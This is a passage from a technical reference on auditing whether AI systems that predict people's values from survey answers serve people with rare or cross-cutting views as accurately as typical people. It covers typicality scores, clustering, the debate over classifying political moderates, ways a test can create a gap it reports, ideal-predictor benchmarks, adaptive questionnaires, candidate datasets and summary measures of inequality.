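combinations they thought of. Twenty yes/no questions contain 190 pairs, and an auditor will tend to pick the ones in the news. A cut-off on a rarity score, such as the least typical tenth by surprisal, also picks up combinations that nobody anticipated. But the people in that group may have nothing in common except being unusual. They could include a religious socialist, a libertarian who wants high tariffs and someone who clicked through the survey without reading it. A system could do very well for one of them and terribly for another, so a developer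 would learn little from the average about what to fix. The cut-off works best as a first pass, after which the auditor looks at which values the people in the group hold.

The auditor can also ask people what matters to them, either by having them rate the importance of each issue or by asking which of their views they would most want an assistant to get right. This can reveal commitments that no questionnaire covers. The answers alone don't identify a minority, because people will most often name things that most people care about, such as family and health. Free-text answers also need sorting into categories, and the human or language model sorting them may put an unusual value in the nearest familiar category.

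### Letting an algorithm find the groups

Clustering methods group people with similar answers, so the auditor doesn't have to know in advance which values go together. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) compared such clusters with demographic groups. They had a language model write a short text profile of each person's values from some of that person's ratings, and trained a second model to predict the person's other ratings from the profile. To form clusters, they drew 100 candidate profiles at random and chose the two, four or eight that gave the best predictions overall when each person was matched to the chosen profile that fitted them best.

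To measure how useful a description of a person is, they calculated how much it reduces the model's average surprisal at the person's real ratings:

$$I = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, R)$$

Here $Y$ is the rating, $X$ is the question and $R$ is the description, which can be a cluster, a demographic group or a set of the person's earlier ratings.

Clustering worked very well on two datasets. Two clusters kept 60% of the information in people's own earlier ratings on a dataset of toxicity judgments from 160 people, and 51% on a survey of about 10,000 Americans' opinions. Eight clusters predicted about as well as individual profiles. The clusters also predicted better than the best demographic grouping of comparable size. Clustering worked less well on ratings of hate speech and on moral judgments, where people's disagreements may not fall into a few patterns.

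Of the five datasets with demographic information, the opinion survey was the only one where a person's full set of demographic details was more informative than an individual value profile. Those details included political affiliation.

These results support grouping people by values, but they don't show that clustering finds minorities. The method picks clusters that reduce total prediction loss, so large groups have more influence on the clusters. Suppose one new cluster would reduce the loss by 0.30 for 3% of people, and another would reduce it by 0.03 for 40%. The average loss falls by 0.009 in the first case and 0.012 in the second, so the algorithm refines the large group. It then assigns the 3% to whichever existing cluster fits them best, even if the fit is poor. With only two clusters on a political survey, a person with cross-cutting views will most likely end up in one of the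 two main camps.

### The dispute over political moderates

Political scientists have argued over a model that sorts people in a similar way, and their dispute shows how easily such a model can misfile people with cross-cutting views. Fowler, Hill and colleagues (2023), in *Moderates*, wanted to know what kind of people give a mix of liberal and conservative answers in surveys. Such people might be centrists, they might hold strong views on both sides, or they might not be paying attention. The researchers therefore built a model with three types of respondent:

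- "Downsians", named after Anthony Downs, have views that follow from their position on a single left–right line.
- "Conversians", named after Philip Converse, have real views that don't fit the line.
- "Inattentives" answer as if at random.

If $y_{ij} = 1$ means that person $i$ answers "yes" to question $j$, the model gives this answer the probability

$$P(y_{ij}=1) = \begin{cases} \Lambda\big(\beta_j(x_i - \alpha_j)\big) & \text{for a Downsian} \\ \lambda_j & \text{for a Conversian} \\ 1/2 & \text{for an inattentive} \end{cases}$$

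The function $\Lambda(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. Here $x_i$ is the person's position on the line, $\alpha_j$ is the position at which both answers are equally likely, and $\beta_j$ is how sharply the question divides left from right. Because $\lambda_j$ does not depend on the person $i$, all Conversians have the same probability of answering "yes" to a given question.

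From these probabilities the model calculates how likely a person's whole set of answers would be under each type. Call these likelihoods $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_3$. For Downsians, $L_1$ is an average over all possible positions on the line. If $w_t$ is the share of the sample that belongs to type $t$, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a particular person belongs to it:

$$P(t \mid y_i) = \frac{w_t\,L_t(y_i)}{w_1 L_1(y_i) + w_2 L_2(y_i) + w_3 L_3(y_i)}$$

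Answers to policy questions can separate the types. For example, three questions can be ordered so that the conservative answer is hardest to accept on the first and easiest on the third. A centrist on the line might answer liberal, liberal, conservative. Someone who answers conservative, liberal, conservative doesn't fit anywhere on the line, because anyone conservative enough for the first question should also be conservative on the second. The real model allows for some inconsistency, so it needs many questions, at least about 20 per person according to Fowler and colleagues.

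They applied the model to 285,485 respondents in American surveys from 2010 to 2018 and classified 72.8% as Downsian, 20.7% as Conversian and 6.5% as inattentive. They concluded that many people who give mixed answers are genuine centrists.

The researchers also checked this conclusion in other ways. One survey asked whether to abolish the minimum wage and whether to raise it to $15 an hour. Downsians near the middle of the line were much more likely than other groups to reject both, as a centrist would. On questions left out of the model, these middle Downsians also chose unpopular options less often than liberals and conservatives did.

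Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a critique also titled *Moderates* and published in the same journal, argue that the model can't support this conclusion. Their main objection is to the shared $\lambda_j$, which limits the Conversian type to one pattern of views, such as a libertarian's. Someone with left-wing economic views and right-wing social views and someone with the reverse can't both fit this type, although neither fits the left–right line.

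They explain the consequence using a map on which each respondent is a point, with economic views on one axis and social views on the other. The model places a line on the map for Downsians, a movable point for Conversians and a fixed point for inattentives, and assigns each person to whichever is closest. More people will be close to the line than to either point because the line covers more of the map. A person in a corner far from the Conversian point is therefore assigned to the line, and the nearest part of the line is its middle. The model therefore treats that person as a centrist, even if they hold strong views on both topics.

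To see how often this could happen, Broockman and Lauderdale simulated 15,000 respondents whose true views they knew. The respondents answered 75 questions, five on each of 15 topics. For a third of them, views on one topic had no relation to views on any other. For another third, left–right ideology determined half of the variation in their views, and for the rest it determined all of it. In each third, 33% of people's true views on the issues were moderate. The model classified them as follows:

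| How much ideology determines views | Classified as Downsian | Classified as Conversian | Classified as centrist Downsian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 75% | 25% | 44% |
| Half | 88% | 12% | 24% |
| Entirely | 94% | 6% | 18% |

Three quarters of the people with no left–right ideology were classified as having one. They were also about twice as likely as the other respondents to be labelled centrist, although their views were no more moderate.

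The size of this error depends on how the simulated people form their views. If each of the 75 questions had been about an unrelated topic, a single set of probabilities $\lambda_j$ would have described the non-ideological people correctly. The model fails because their answers to questions on the same topic are correlated, and the Downsian type is the only one that allows correlation. Real surveys often ask several questions about abortion or guns, so the problem is likely to arise in practice.

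Another test in the critique doesn't depend on these invented types. The researchers simulated the original surveys, keeping the correlations between questions but drawing every respondent from a single distribution. The model's estimated share of Downsians was about the same in these datasets as in the real ones. The 72.8% figure therefore seems to reflect how strongly the questions correlate, and it can't show how many people are of each type.

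When Downsians can have positions on two dimensions instead of one, the model classifies even more people as Downsian, and the two sides also disagree about what this means. Fowler and colleagues think it may show that public opinion has more structure than the one-dimensional model suggests. Broockman and Lauderdale reply that the second dimension makes the same problem worse, because the comparison is now between a plane and a point. They also cite earlier research on what people say they want on each issue. On a typical issue, only 18% of voters supported a policy more moderate than both parties', and people with mixed views were no more likely to do so than consistent liberals or conservatives.

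A search found no published reply by the original authors, though Anthony Fowler gave feedback on the critique. The critique gives good reason not to treat people as centrists merely because the model places them in the middle of the line. It doesn't show how many of them are cross-cutting, because its simulated populations are invented. The answers on the minimum wage are still evidence that the middle group includes some real centrists.

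### How a one-dimensional score can reverse a gap

Any audit that places people on a single left-right scale can miss unusual combinations of values. Suppose a survey has five questions on economics and five on social issues, and each conservative answer counts +1 and each liberal answer −1. A person who gives five conservative answers on economics and five liberal ones on social issues scores 0. So does someone who leans slightly conservative on half the questions and slightly liberal on the other half. If the auditor measures how unusual people are by their distance from the middle, both look perfectly typical.

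This can hide a gap or even make it appear reversed. Suppose 10% of people have cross-cutting views, and the system is 50% accurate for them and 80% accurate for everyone else. If everyone with cross-cutting views scores near 0, they make up 30% of the middle third of the population. Accuracy in that third is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 = 71%, compared with 80% in the other two thirds. An auditor would conclude that the system is least accurate for typical people.

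The same error can occur inside the system under audit. A system that summarises people by one left–right number would give the person with a score of 0 about even odds of agreeing with each question that splits people evenly, although their answers follow a simple rule. With two numbers, one for economics and one for social issues, the system would predict all ten answers.

An auditor can avoid this by using a score that accounts for combinations, such as surprisal under a joint model, or by measuring views on each topic separately. If the groups come from clustering, the method has to allow several clusters of people who don't fit the main line. The auditor should also check whether the results change with the number of clusters. The questions should offer more than two options, because a yes/no question about a $15 minimum wage can't distinguish a person who wants $14 from one who wants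 no minimum wage.

### When an unusual answer counts as a minority commitment

Some rare answers come from people who misread the question, clicked at random or had never thought about the subject, and who wouldn't mind an AI system getting those answers wrong. Auditors who want to protect minorities should therefore apply four tests before treating an unusual view, or combination of views, as a minority commitment.

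The auditor has to define "rare" by naming a reference population and a threshold, such as views held by fewer than 10% of the country's adults. No threshold is correct in itself, so it helps to report results for 5% as well. When measuring how rare a combination is, the auditor should count only the views the person cares about, because with enough questions everyone's full set of answers is rare.

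**Is it stable?** A single survey can't distinguish a mistake from a real view that departs from the person's general ideology, such as a conservative's support for abortion rights. Broockman and Lauderdale show how repeated surveys can separate the two:

$$y_{ijt} = \beta_j(x_i - \alpha_j) + \nu_{ij} + \epsilon_{ijt}$$

The first term is what the person's left–right position predicts for question $j$. The term $\nu_{ij}$ is the part of the person's departure from that prediction that stays the same from one survey to the next, and $\epsilon_{ijt}$ is the part that changes. A minority commitment should therefore show up in $\nu_{ij}$ and a one-off error in $\epsilon_{ijt}$.

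Repeating a survey just once and keeping only the people who give the same answers can remove most random answerers from an apparent minority. Suppose 30 of 1,000 respondents really hold a rare pair of views, and another 65 answer at random, which is close to the 6.5% that Fowler and colleagues classified as inattentive. A random answerer has a one in four chance of giving any particular pair of yes/no answers, so about 16 will seem to hold the rare pair, making up about a third of the apparent minority. Only about 4 would give the same pair again in a second survey. If all 30 real holders repeat their answers, the share of random answerers falls to about an eighth.

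The number of careless respondents is uncertain. In the survey with 133 policy questions, the model classified fewer than 1% of respondents as inattentive. But careless respondents are hard for any system to predict, so even a few could create a false accuracy gap for a group this small.

**Does it matter to the person?** Psychologists distinguish attitude importance, how much someone cares about an issue, from moral conviction, the sense that their position is a matter of right and wrong. Someone may care a great deal about a tax because of what it costs them, without thinking its supporters are immoral. Auditors can ask about both, but importance is the better test here because a person can reasonably want an assistant to get their interests right as well as their principles.

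Importance ratings can also be used to weight errors:

$$e_i^{w} = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,e_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}}$$

where $e_{ij}$ is the error on answer $j$ and $w_{ij}$ is how important person $i$ says the issue is. Take the woman from the beginning of this reference who thinks nobody should be allowed to inherit anything. If the system gets nine of her ten scored answers right and misses only inheritance, her ordinary error is 0.10. If she rates inheritance 5 and everything else 1, her weighted error is 5/14, or 0.36.

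The weighted error better measures how badly the system has misunderstood her, but it's noisier. Her ten answers now carry as much information as about six equally weighted ones, by the formula for effective sample size. The ratings have to come from the person, because weights set by an auditor would reflect the auditor's priorities. An audit should report both weighted and unweighted errors. If the gap appears only after weighting, the system is no less accurate for these people overall, but it makes its mistakes on the issues they care about most.

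The auditor should define the groups before seeing any errors, as with the typicality scores. Twenty yes/no questions form 190 pairs, each with two cross-cutting patterns, which gives 380 possible groups. If the system treated everyone equally and the auditor tested all 380 at the usual 5% significance level, about 19 would still show a gap by chance. If the groups are clusters, the auditor should find them in one set of respondents and measure errors in another. A group that someone notices only after looking at the results may still be worth studying, but the auditor should test it on a fresh sample.

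### Four people

Suppose an auditor has set the threshold at 10% of the country's adults and surveyed everyone twice, two months apart. Four respondents stand out in the first survey:

| Person | Share of adults with the same views | Second survey | Importance, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman who would abolish inheritance | 3% | Same answer | 5 |
| A weekly churchgoer who wants stricter gun laws, lower taxes and more immigration | 2% for all four, 12% for church and gun laws | Same answers | 5 for church and gun laws, 2 for the rest |
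| A woman who picks the middle option on every question | 1% | Same answers | 1 or 2 on everything |
| A man who would both abolish the minimum wage and raise it to $15 | 2% | Rejects both | 5 |

The woman who opposes inheritance has a minority commitment. An auditor who looked only for pairs of views named in advance would miss her, because her other opinions are ordinary.

The churchgoer is harder to classify. His four views are rare in combination, but he cares about only two of them, and 12% of adults share those two, which puts him just outside the threshold. If only 3% of the people in the system's training data both attend church weekly and support stricter gun laws, he would count as a minority there, and the system may well have learned to predict the opposite of his view on guns. The audit should leave him out of its main minority group and include him in a separate analysis that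 uses the training data as the reference population.

The woman who always picks the middle option is unusual and consistent, but nothing in her answers suggests a commitment. She still belongs in the analysis of atypical people, since the system might infer strong opinions she doesn't have. Lower accuracy for people like her would be a different finding from lower accuracy for people with rare, deeply held views.

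The man with two incompatible views on the minimum wage probably misread a question or wasn't paying attention. His importance rating isn't evidence against this, because someone who clicks without reading can click 5 as easily as any other number.

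## Building a test that does not create the gap it reports

Even after defining who counts as unusual, an auditor can build a test that shows a gap for any system, including a perfect one. This happens when the auditor uses the same answers to measure both the system's error and how unusual each person is.

In the earlier population, 80% of people hold either both view A and view B or neither. If a system is given only a person's answer on view A, its best strategy is to predict that their answer on view B matches, which is right for 80% of people. If the auditor then sorts people by the surprisal of both answers, the system's accuracy is 100% for typical people and 0% for atypical people. The test reports this gap of 100 percentage points even though no system given only view A could be more accurate overall.

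### The size of the effect for normally distributed answers

If answers follow a multivariate normal distribution, an auditor can calculate the effect exactly. Let $a$ be a person's shown answers and $b$ their scored answers. The best guess for the scored answers is

$$m(a) = \mu_b + \Sigma_{ba}\Sigma_{aa}^{-1}(a-\mu_a)$$

where $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ are the average answers, $\Sigma_{aa}$ is the covariance matrix of the shown answers, and $\Sigma_{ba}$ contains the covariances between scored and shown answers. The errors of this guess have the covariance matrix $S = \Sigma_{bb} - \Sigma_{ba}\Sigma_{aa}^{-1}\Sigma_{ab}$, which is the same whatever the shown answers are. The squared Mahalanobis distance of the whole profile then splits into two parts:

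$$D^2(a,b) = (a-\mu_a)^\top \Sigma_{aa}^{-1}(a-\mu_a) \;+\; (b-m(a))^\top S^{-1}(b-m(a))$$

The first part of $D^2$ is the distance of the shown answers from their average. The second part is the squared error of the best guess, standardised by the usual size of such errors. An auditor who sorts people by $D^2$ therefore partly sorts them by error.

Suppose there is one shown and one scored answer, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the two correlate at 0.5. The best guess for the scored answer is half the shown answer. Its expected squared error is 0.75 whatever the shown answer is, so the system serves people with extreme shown answers as well as anyone else. The whole-profile distance is

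$$D^2 = a^2 + \frac{(b - a/2)^2}{0.75}$$

The two terms are independent and have the same distribution, so each makes up half of $D^2$ on average. Among people at a given distance, the best possible predictor therefore has an expected squared error of $0.75 \times D^2/2 = 0.375\,D^2$. This error is 0.375 at a squared distance of 1 and six times as large, 2.25, at a squared distance of 6.

Asking more questions weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. With $m$ answers in total, the expected standardised squared error per scored answer is $D^2/m$, however many of the answers the system sees. Under the best possible predictor, the least typical tenth of people have 3.3 times the average error with two answers and about 1.4 times with 50.

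### Who bears the error, and whether a system could do better

Sorting people by their whole profile is a legitimate way to find out whose inferred profiles are wrong. In the example with views A and B, all the wrong profiles belong to people with cross-cutting views. An audit should report this even though nobody could have predicted view B from view A, because the errors affect those people just the same.

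The same figures can't show whether the system does worse for these people than it could. That requires comparing its predictions with the best predictions anyone could make from the shown answers. Without this comparison, a developer might try to fix a model that has nothing wrong with it, when only asking people more questions would help.

Treating the whole-profile gap as a target would be even worse, because a system that always guessed that views A and B don't match would be right about everyone with cross-cutting views and wrong about the other 80% of people.

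This is a well-known problem in forecasting, where judging forecasts only on extreme outcomes can make a bad forecast look better than an ideal one. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared an ideal forecast with one that was deliberately 2.5 units too high. Over all outcomes, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the ideal forecast and 6.96 for the exaggerated one. On roughly the largest 5% of outcomes, it was 2.12 for the ideal forecast and 1.61 for the exaggerated one.

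*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that separating forecasts by outcome is enough to bias an evaluation. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) cites a study from the same year that still makes this mistake by scoring forecasts only when an extreme event has occurred.

Lerch and colleagues recommend sorting by the forecast instead of the outcome. Here, that would mean sorting people by the answers shown to the system or by the system's guesses. This avoids creating a false gap, but it would miss many of the people the audit is about. The churchgoer who wants stricter gun laws looks ordinary if the system has asked him only about church and taxes.

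### What sorting answers remove and what they leave

The solution is to use only the sorting answers to judge how unusual each person is. This removes the part of the gap caused by random noise in the scored answers.

Suppose everyone in a population has the same views on 30 questions, but each answer has a 5% chance of being a slip. The best prediction is always the common answer. An auditor shows the system ten of a person's answers and scores its predictions of ten others. If the auditor identifies atypical people by counting slips across those 20 answers, the best prediction has zero error for people with no slips and an average error of 15% for people with three. If the auditor counts slips in the remaining ten answers instead, the expected error is 5% for everyone.

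The answers shown to the system should stay out of the typicality score for a similar reason. A slip in one of them can make someone look unusual and also mislead the system. Using separate answers to score typicality doesn't protect against people who click at random throughout, since they will look unusual and be hard to predict in every block.

Sorting answers also leave any real dependence between a person's answers. Someone whose sorting answers are unusual probably has some unusual scored answers too, and the shown answers may not reveal this. To see how much of a gap can remain, add a third answer $c$ to the normal example, correlated at 0.5 with each of the other two. If the auditor sorts people by $c$ alone, the expected squared error of the best guess is $0.6875 + 0.0625\,c^2$. Here is the error of that same ideal predictor under three ways of sorting:

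| Answers used to sort people | Error for everyone | Error for the least typical tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Shown answer only | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Sorting answer only | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| Shown and scored answers | 0.75 | 2.48 |

Sorting people with a separate set of answers removes most of the gap in this example, but the least typical tenth still has 28% more error than average. The remaining gap exists because unusual people are harder to predict from the shown answer, not because of how the test is built. No system could avoid it without asking them something else. The auditor therefore needs to know how large this unavoidable gap is before blaming the system for the gap in its results.

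### Assigning questions and people

The shown block should match the deployed system's input as closely as possible. If the system normally asks ten questions, the block should contain ten. The scored and sorting blocks can split most of the remaining questions. Each block should cover all the main topics, because a system can hardly predict views on religion from answers about taxes, and a typicality score that omits religion won't identify people whose religious views are unusual.

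Near-duplicate questions have to go in the same block. If the shown block contains a near-copy of a scored question, the system looks more accurate than it is, as Chuang and colleagues' test showed. A near-copy in the sorting block makes the test itself create a gap again. If the sorting and scored answers in the normal example correlated at 0.95, the ideal predictor's error for the least typical tenth would be 2.41, almost as high as if the auditor had sorted by the scored answer itself.

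High correlations in the data will reveal most duplicates. The questionnaire's structure reveals others, because researchers often measure one trait with several similar questions. Those questions should stay in the same block, but distinct questions on a topic can go in different blocks.

The auditor should then rotate the blocks, as Jiang and colleagues did with their scored questions, so that the result doesn't depend on which questions were scored. If the test includes a sorting block, the auditor can divide the available questions into three parts and assign them to the three roles in each of the six possible ways.

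When the blocks rotate, averaging each person's typicality score and error across arrangements puts the scored answers back into the typicality score. For example, if one arrangement sorts people by block C and scores block B, and another does the reverse, both averages depend on both blocks. The auditor has to sort people afresh in each arrangement, calculate the gap there, and average only the gaps. Six arrangements of the same people don't provide six times as much evidence, so margins of error should come from resampling people, with all of a person's results kept together.

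Both people and questions should be split into training and test sets. Answers from people in the test set shouldn't be used to train the system or to fit the joint model behind the typicality scores. If a survey interviews several members of a household, they should all go in the same set, because relatives often share unusual values.

### Running the same audit on an ideal predictor

To find out how large a gap to expect from a perfect system, the auditor can simulate one:

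1. Fit a joint model to the shown, scored and sorting answers of people outside the test.
2. Draw several thousand artificial people from the model, each with a full set of answers.
3. For each artificial person, use the model to calculate the probability of every scored answer given the shown answers alone, and take the best guess. The best guess is the likeliest answer if the audit measures the share of wrong guesses, the median if it measures absolute error, and the mean if it measures squared error.
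4. Sort the artificial people by their sorting answers, with the same typicality score and cut-offs as in the real audit, and measure the gap.

The simulated people come from the same model that makes the guesses, so no other method could predict them better from the shown answers. Suppose the real system is 74% accurate for typical people and 62% accurate for atypical ones, while this ideal predictor is 80% and 73% accurate for their simulated counterparts. The system's gap is 12 points, and 7 of those would remain even if it predicted as well as possible. If the auditor repeats the simulation many times, each time with as many people as the real test has, they can also see how much the gap varies by chance.

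The simulation step has a precedent in research on voting advice applications, websites that match voters to candidates by comparing their answers to policy questions. *Estimating the Recommendation Certainty in Candidate-Based Voting Advice Applications* (Bachmann, van der Weijden et al., 2026) presents a way to tell users how far their recommended candidates might still change. It fits a model to candidates' answers, then uses the model to generate many plausible ways a user might complete the questionnaire. With 100 generated completions, the estimate of how closely the current recommendations matched the final ones was off by 6.30 percentage points on average, compared with 7.27 points when using a single best guess for each missing answer. Going from 100 to 1,000 completions lowered the error by only 0.02 points.

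Their model gives each person a position on a two-dimensional map and assumes that answers are unrelated among people at the same position. That suits their purpose but would be risky in an audit. The simulation would contain too few people whose views don't fit the map, and their unusual answers would be random, without the consistent pattern that real people with cross-cutting values have. The expected gap could then be badly wrong, most likely too small.

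The auditor can check the joint model by using it to predict the real people in the test. If it is about as accurate for them as for the simulated people in every stratum, the benchmark is probably sound. If it is much less accurate for real atypical people than for simulated ones, it describes them poorly, and the auditor should report that the unavoidable gap is unknown. The predictor also isn't ideal if the system under audit predicts real people more accurately than it does.

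Comparing very different methods also helps estimate the limit on accuracy. Jiang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on other respondents' answers to the World Values Survey, and it was 73.6% accurate. Their vote among the most similar respondents was 73.7% accurate. This suggests that 74% may be near the limit, though both methods could be missing the same thing. The vote was only 70.4% accurate when it drew on 1,600 people instead of the whole training pool, so a benchmark that uses a small sample can make a system look closer to the limit than it is.

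### Questions that are informative on average

Even a system that makes the best possible predictions from the answers it receives can serve people with unusual combinations of values badly if it asks the wrong questions.

Questions can be chosen in advance or one at a time. Smartvote, the largest voting advice application in Switzerland, offers voters a full questionnaire of 75 questions and a rapid version. *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (2025) reports that the rapid version consists of the 30 policy questions Smartvote's designers consider most important. An adaptive questionnaire instead picks each question based on the user's earlier answers. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between how much information the application collects and how accurate its recommendation will be.

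Bachmann, Sarasua and Bernstein (2024), in *Fast and Adaptive Questionnaires for Voting Advice Applications*, tested the idea on 1,912 candidates in the 2019 Swiss election. They used 290 of them as stand-ins for voters and the rest to build a two-dimensional map. For every question $k$ that a user hasn't answered, their best method calculates

$$\sum_{y \in \{0,1\}} P(y_k = y \mid a)\;\mathrm{Var}\big[\text{other unanswered questions} \mid a,\, y_k = y\big]$$

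For each question, the adaptive method calculates how much uncertainty about the other answers would remain after a "no" and after a "yes", weighted by how likely each reply is. It then asks the question with the lowest result. After 31 questions, 74% of the candidates it recommended were ones the user would also have got after answering all 75. The rapid version, which had 31 questions at the time, achieved 40%. Some of the difference arose because the adaptive method also filled in the missing answers before matching. With that step added, the rapid version reached 47%.

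Those averages cover all users, and there is reason to suspect that people with unusual combinations of values gain less. The method rates a question by how much its answer reveals about other answers, according to the map. It therefore rates a question whose answers don't follow the map as nearly useless, even if that question would reveal a cross-cutting view. Another method in the study, which only estimates the user's position on the map, treats such questions as "noisy" and ignores them.

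The test had little chance of detecting the problem, because it used only politicians from the seven major parties as stand-ins for voters. Bachmann and colleagues left out candidates from small parties to make their figures easier to read. The map was also built from candidates' answers. According to the University of Zurich, an adaptive method needs many earlier answers, and Smartvote has those from candidates before voters arrive. Voters may well combine views in ways that few politicians do.

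Questions about rare views also provide little information on average, because the average information a question gives about other answers can't exceed its own entropy. If 3% of people would abolish inheritance, a yes/no question about doing so has an entropy of 0.19 bits, compared with 1 bit for a question that splits people evenly. A method that maximises average information will therefore rarely ask this question, even though the answer has a surprisal of 5.1 bits for someone who does want to abolish inheritance.

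Asking more questions may help more than choosing them carefully. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, had language models predict the answers of 500 people in a long-running German household survey. They started with demographic details, then added as many as 728 other answers, beginning with the questions that divided people most evenly. Adding the answers in random order worked about as well.

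In one configuration they also divided the scored questions into thirds by how often the model was right without any information about the person. Accuracy rose by 8.6 points on the hardest third and 2.2 points on the easiest between the smallest set of shown answers and the largest. This is encouraging for people who often give uncommon answers, because the common answer is often wrong on the hardest questions. But the results are broken down by question, not by person, and only about seven of the 183 scored questions concerned attitudes, values or personality. The smallest set that went beyond demographics also had 182 questions, so the comparison is little help in choosing ten.

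About 76% of Smartvote users leave the questionnaire incomplete, and 34% answer fewer than 30 questions. In an experiment by Bachmann, van der Weijden and colleagues, one group saw an exaggerated estimate of how settled their recommendations were and answered 49 questions on average, while those who saw the genuine estimate answered 63. If a system's confidence estimate is too high for someone with unusual values, that person could stop answering too early, or the system could stop asking.

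An auditor can measure these effects by testing the system with its normal questions and stopping rule, then with the same number of questions for everyone, and then with random questions from the shown block. If the gap shrinks in the second test, early stopping is part of the cause. If random questions narrow it further, the way the system chooses questions is probably also a cause. Each test needs its own ideal-predictor benchmark, because the unavoidable gap depends on which questions the system asked.

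All three tests must use the same scored questions, and the system must never be able to ask them. One of the 2024 Smartvote tests measured accuracy only on the questions a method hadn't yet asked. Methods that asked the most uncertain questions first were then scored on the easy ones, so their accuracy approached 100% before they had asked every question.

### Datasets

The three-block design needs many answers per person, which rules out most public surveys. These are the main candidates:

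| Dataset | People | Questions | Main limitation for an audit of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey, as prepared by Jiang and colleagues | 93,279 in more than 70 countries | 253 | No second set of answers from the same people |
| German Socio-Economic Panel, as prepared by Kinzinger and Hartmann | 16,055 | 949 | Only 61 questions on attitudes, values and personality |
| Smartvote 2023, Zurich voters | 1,122 | 75 | Users chose to visit a political website |
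| Twin-2K-500 | 2,058 in the United States | 500 | Few distinct measures of values |

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, collected the last of these to test "digital twins", language models that try to answer as a particular person would. They recruited participants online in early 2025 to match the American population by age, sex and ethnicity. Of the 2,509 people who completed the first survey, 2,058 completed all four, spending an average of 2.4 hours in total. The first three surveys asked 279 questions about personality and values, along with tests of reasoning, economic games, psychology experiments and 40 decisions about whether to buy a product at a given price. Two weeks after the third, the final survey repeated the experiments and the purchase decisions, 88 questions in all.

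One of the three data files describes the person, another holds the answers to predict, and the third holds repeated answers, which show how consistently people respond. Given the first file, GPT-4.1-mini predicted the answers in the second with 71.7% accuracy, compared with 59.2% for random guessing. This accuracy measure gives partial credit for near misses.

That ready-made split doesn't suit an audit of values. The answers to predict are mostly responses to experiments and prices. The final survey repeated ten questions about what participants themselves support, such as increased deportations, but not the scales for values and personality. An auditor would therefore have to make new blocks from the first file. That file has 46 questions on agency and communion (roughly, getting ahead and getting along), individualism and collectivism, and care for the environment. Grouping near-duplicates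 reduces these to seven scores, or two or three per block. Adding the personality scales would help fill the blocks, but those scales measure something other than values.

The sample also has 345 people who call themselves very liberal and 137 who call themselves very conservative. An auditor who used it as the reference population without weights could therefore overstate how unusual very conservative people are. The least typical tenth of the sample would contain about 206 people.

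The World Values Survey is the best starting point for most audits because it has enough value questions to put about 84 in each block and enough people to study rare combinations within larger samples. The German panel has followed people for decades, but an answer that changes after several years may reflect a real change of mind. The panel's licence also prevented Kinzinger and Hartmann from testing closed commercial models. An auditor who needs broad questions about values and a second set of answers within weeks will probably have to run a new survey.

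## Comparing error between typical and atypical people

After sorting people by typicality and measuring each person's error, an auditor has to summarize hundreds of errors in a few figures that others can check. Several summary measures are common, and they can lead to opposite conclusions.

The first of three imaginary systems is 80% accurate for most people but 50% accurate for the least typical tenth, as in the earlier example. The second is also 80% accurate for most people and 50% accurate for a tenth, but that tenth is a random mix of typical and unusual people. The third is 55% accurate for typical people and 50% accurate for the least typical tenth.

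| Summary | Fails unusual people | Fails a random tenth | Fails nearly everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 77% | 77% | 54.5% |
| Difference, typical minus atypical | 30 points | 0 | 5 points |
| Ratio, atypical to typical | 0.63 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Slope of accuracy on typicality | 0.16 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Mean of the worst-served tenth | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
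| Gini coefficient | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.008 |

### What each summary can miss

The difference compares average accuracy in two strata, which are bands of people with similar typicality scores. It is the easiest summary to explain, because a difference of 30 points means 30 more wrong answers in every hundred the system fills in. But it depends on where the auditor sets the boundary between strata. For the system that fails unusual people, widening the lowest stratum from the least typical tenth to the least typical fifth halves the difference from 30 points to 15.

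A ratio can make the gap between typical and atypical people look small or large, depending on whether the auditor divides accuracies or errors. If accuracy is 98% for typical people and 95% for atypical people, the accuracy ratio is 0.97 but the error ratio is 2.5. Both describe a difference of 3 points, so the auditor should report the underlying figures with any ratio.

The slope uses everyone instead of two groups. The auditor fits a straight line

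$$a_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t_i + \epsilon_i$$

where $a_i$ is person $i$'s accuracy and $t_i$ is the person's typicality, here a percentile from 0 (least typical) to 1. A straight line fits badly if accuracy drops only at the extreme. For the system that fails unusual people, the line puts accuracy in the least typical tenth at about 70%, when it is really 50%. Noise in the typicality score also flattens the slope. If half the variance in the scores comes from having too few sorting answers, the measured slope will be about half its true size.

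The worst-served tenth is the 10% of people whose answers the system predicts least accurately. Finding them doesn't require a typicality score, but without one, we can't tell whether they are unusual.

The coefficient of variation (CV) and the Gini coefficient measure how unevenly accuracy is spread over individuals:

$$\mathrm{CV} = \frac{\sigma_a}{\mu_a} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{Gini} = \frac{\sum_u \sum_v |a_u - a_v|}{2N^2\mu_a}$$

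Here $\mu_a$ and $\sigma_a$ are the mean and standard deviation of people's accuracies, and $N$ is the number of people. The Gini coefficient is the average gap in accuracy between two people picked at random, divided by twice the mean accuracy. Neither formula includes typicality, so the first two systems in the table get identical scores.

In an audit of how well the system serves unusual people, the accuracy in each stratum and the difference between strata should come first. The slope is a useful check that the result doesn't depend on one cut-off. The CV and the Gini coefficient measure how unevenly the system serves people for any reason, not only unusual values.

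### Why a smaller gap can be bad news

The system that fails nearly everyone scores better on every summary of inequality in the table than the one that fails only unusual people, even though its profiles are no more accurate for unusual people and much less accurate for everyone else.

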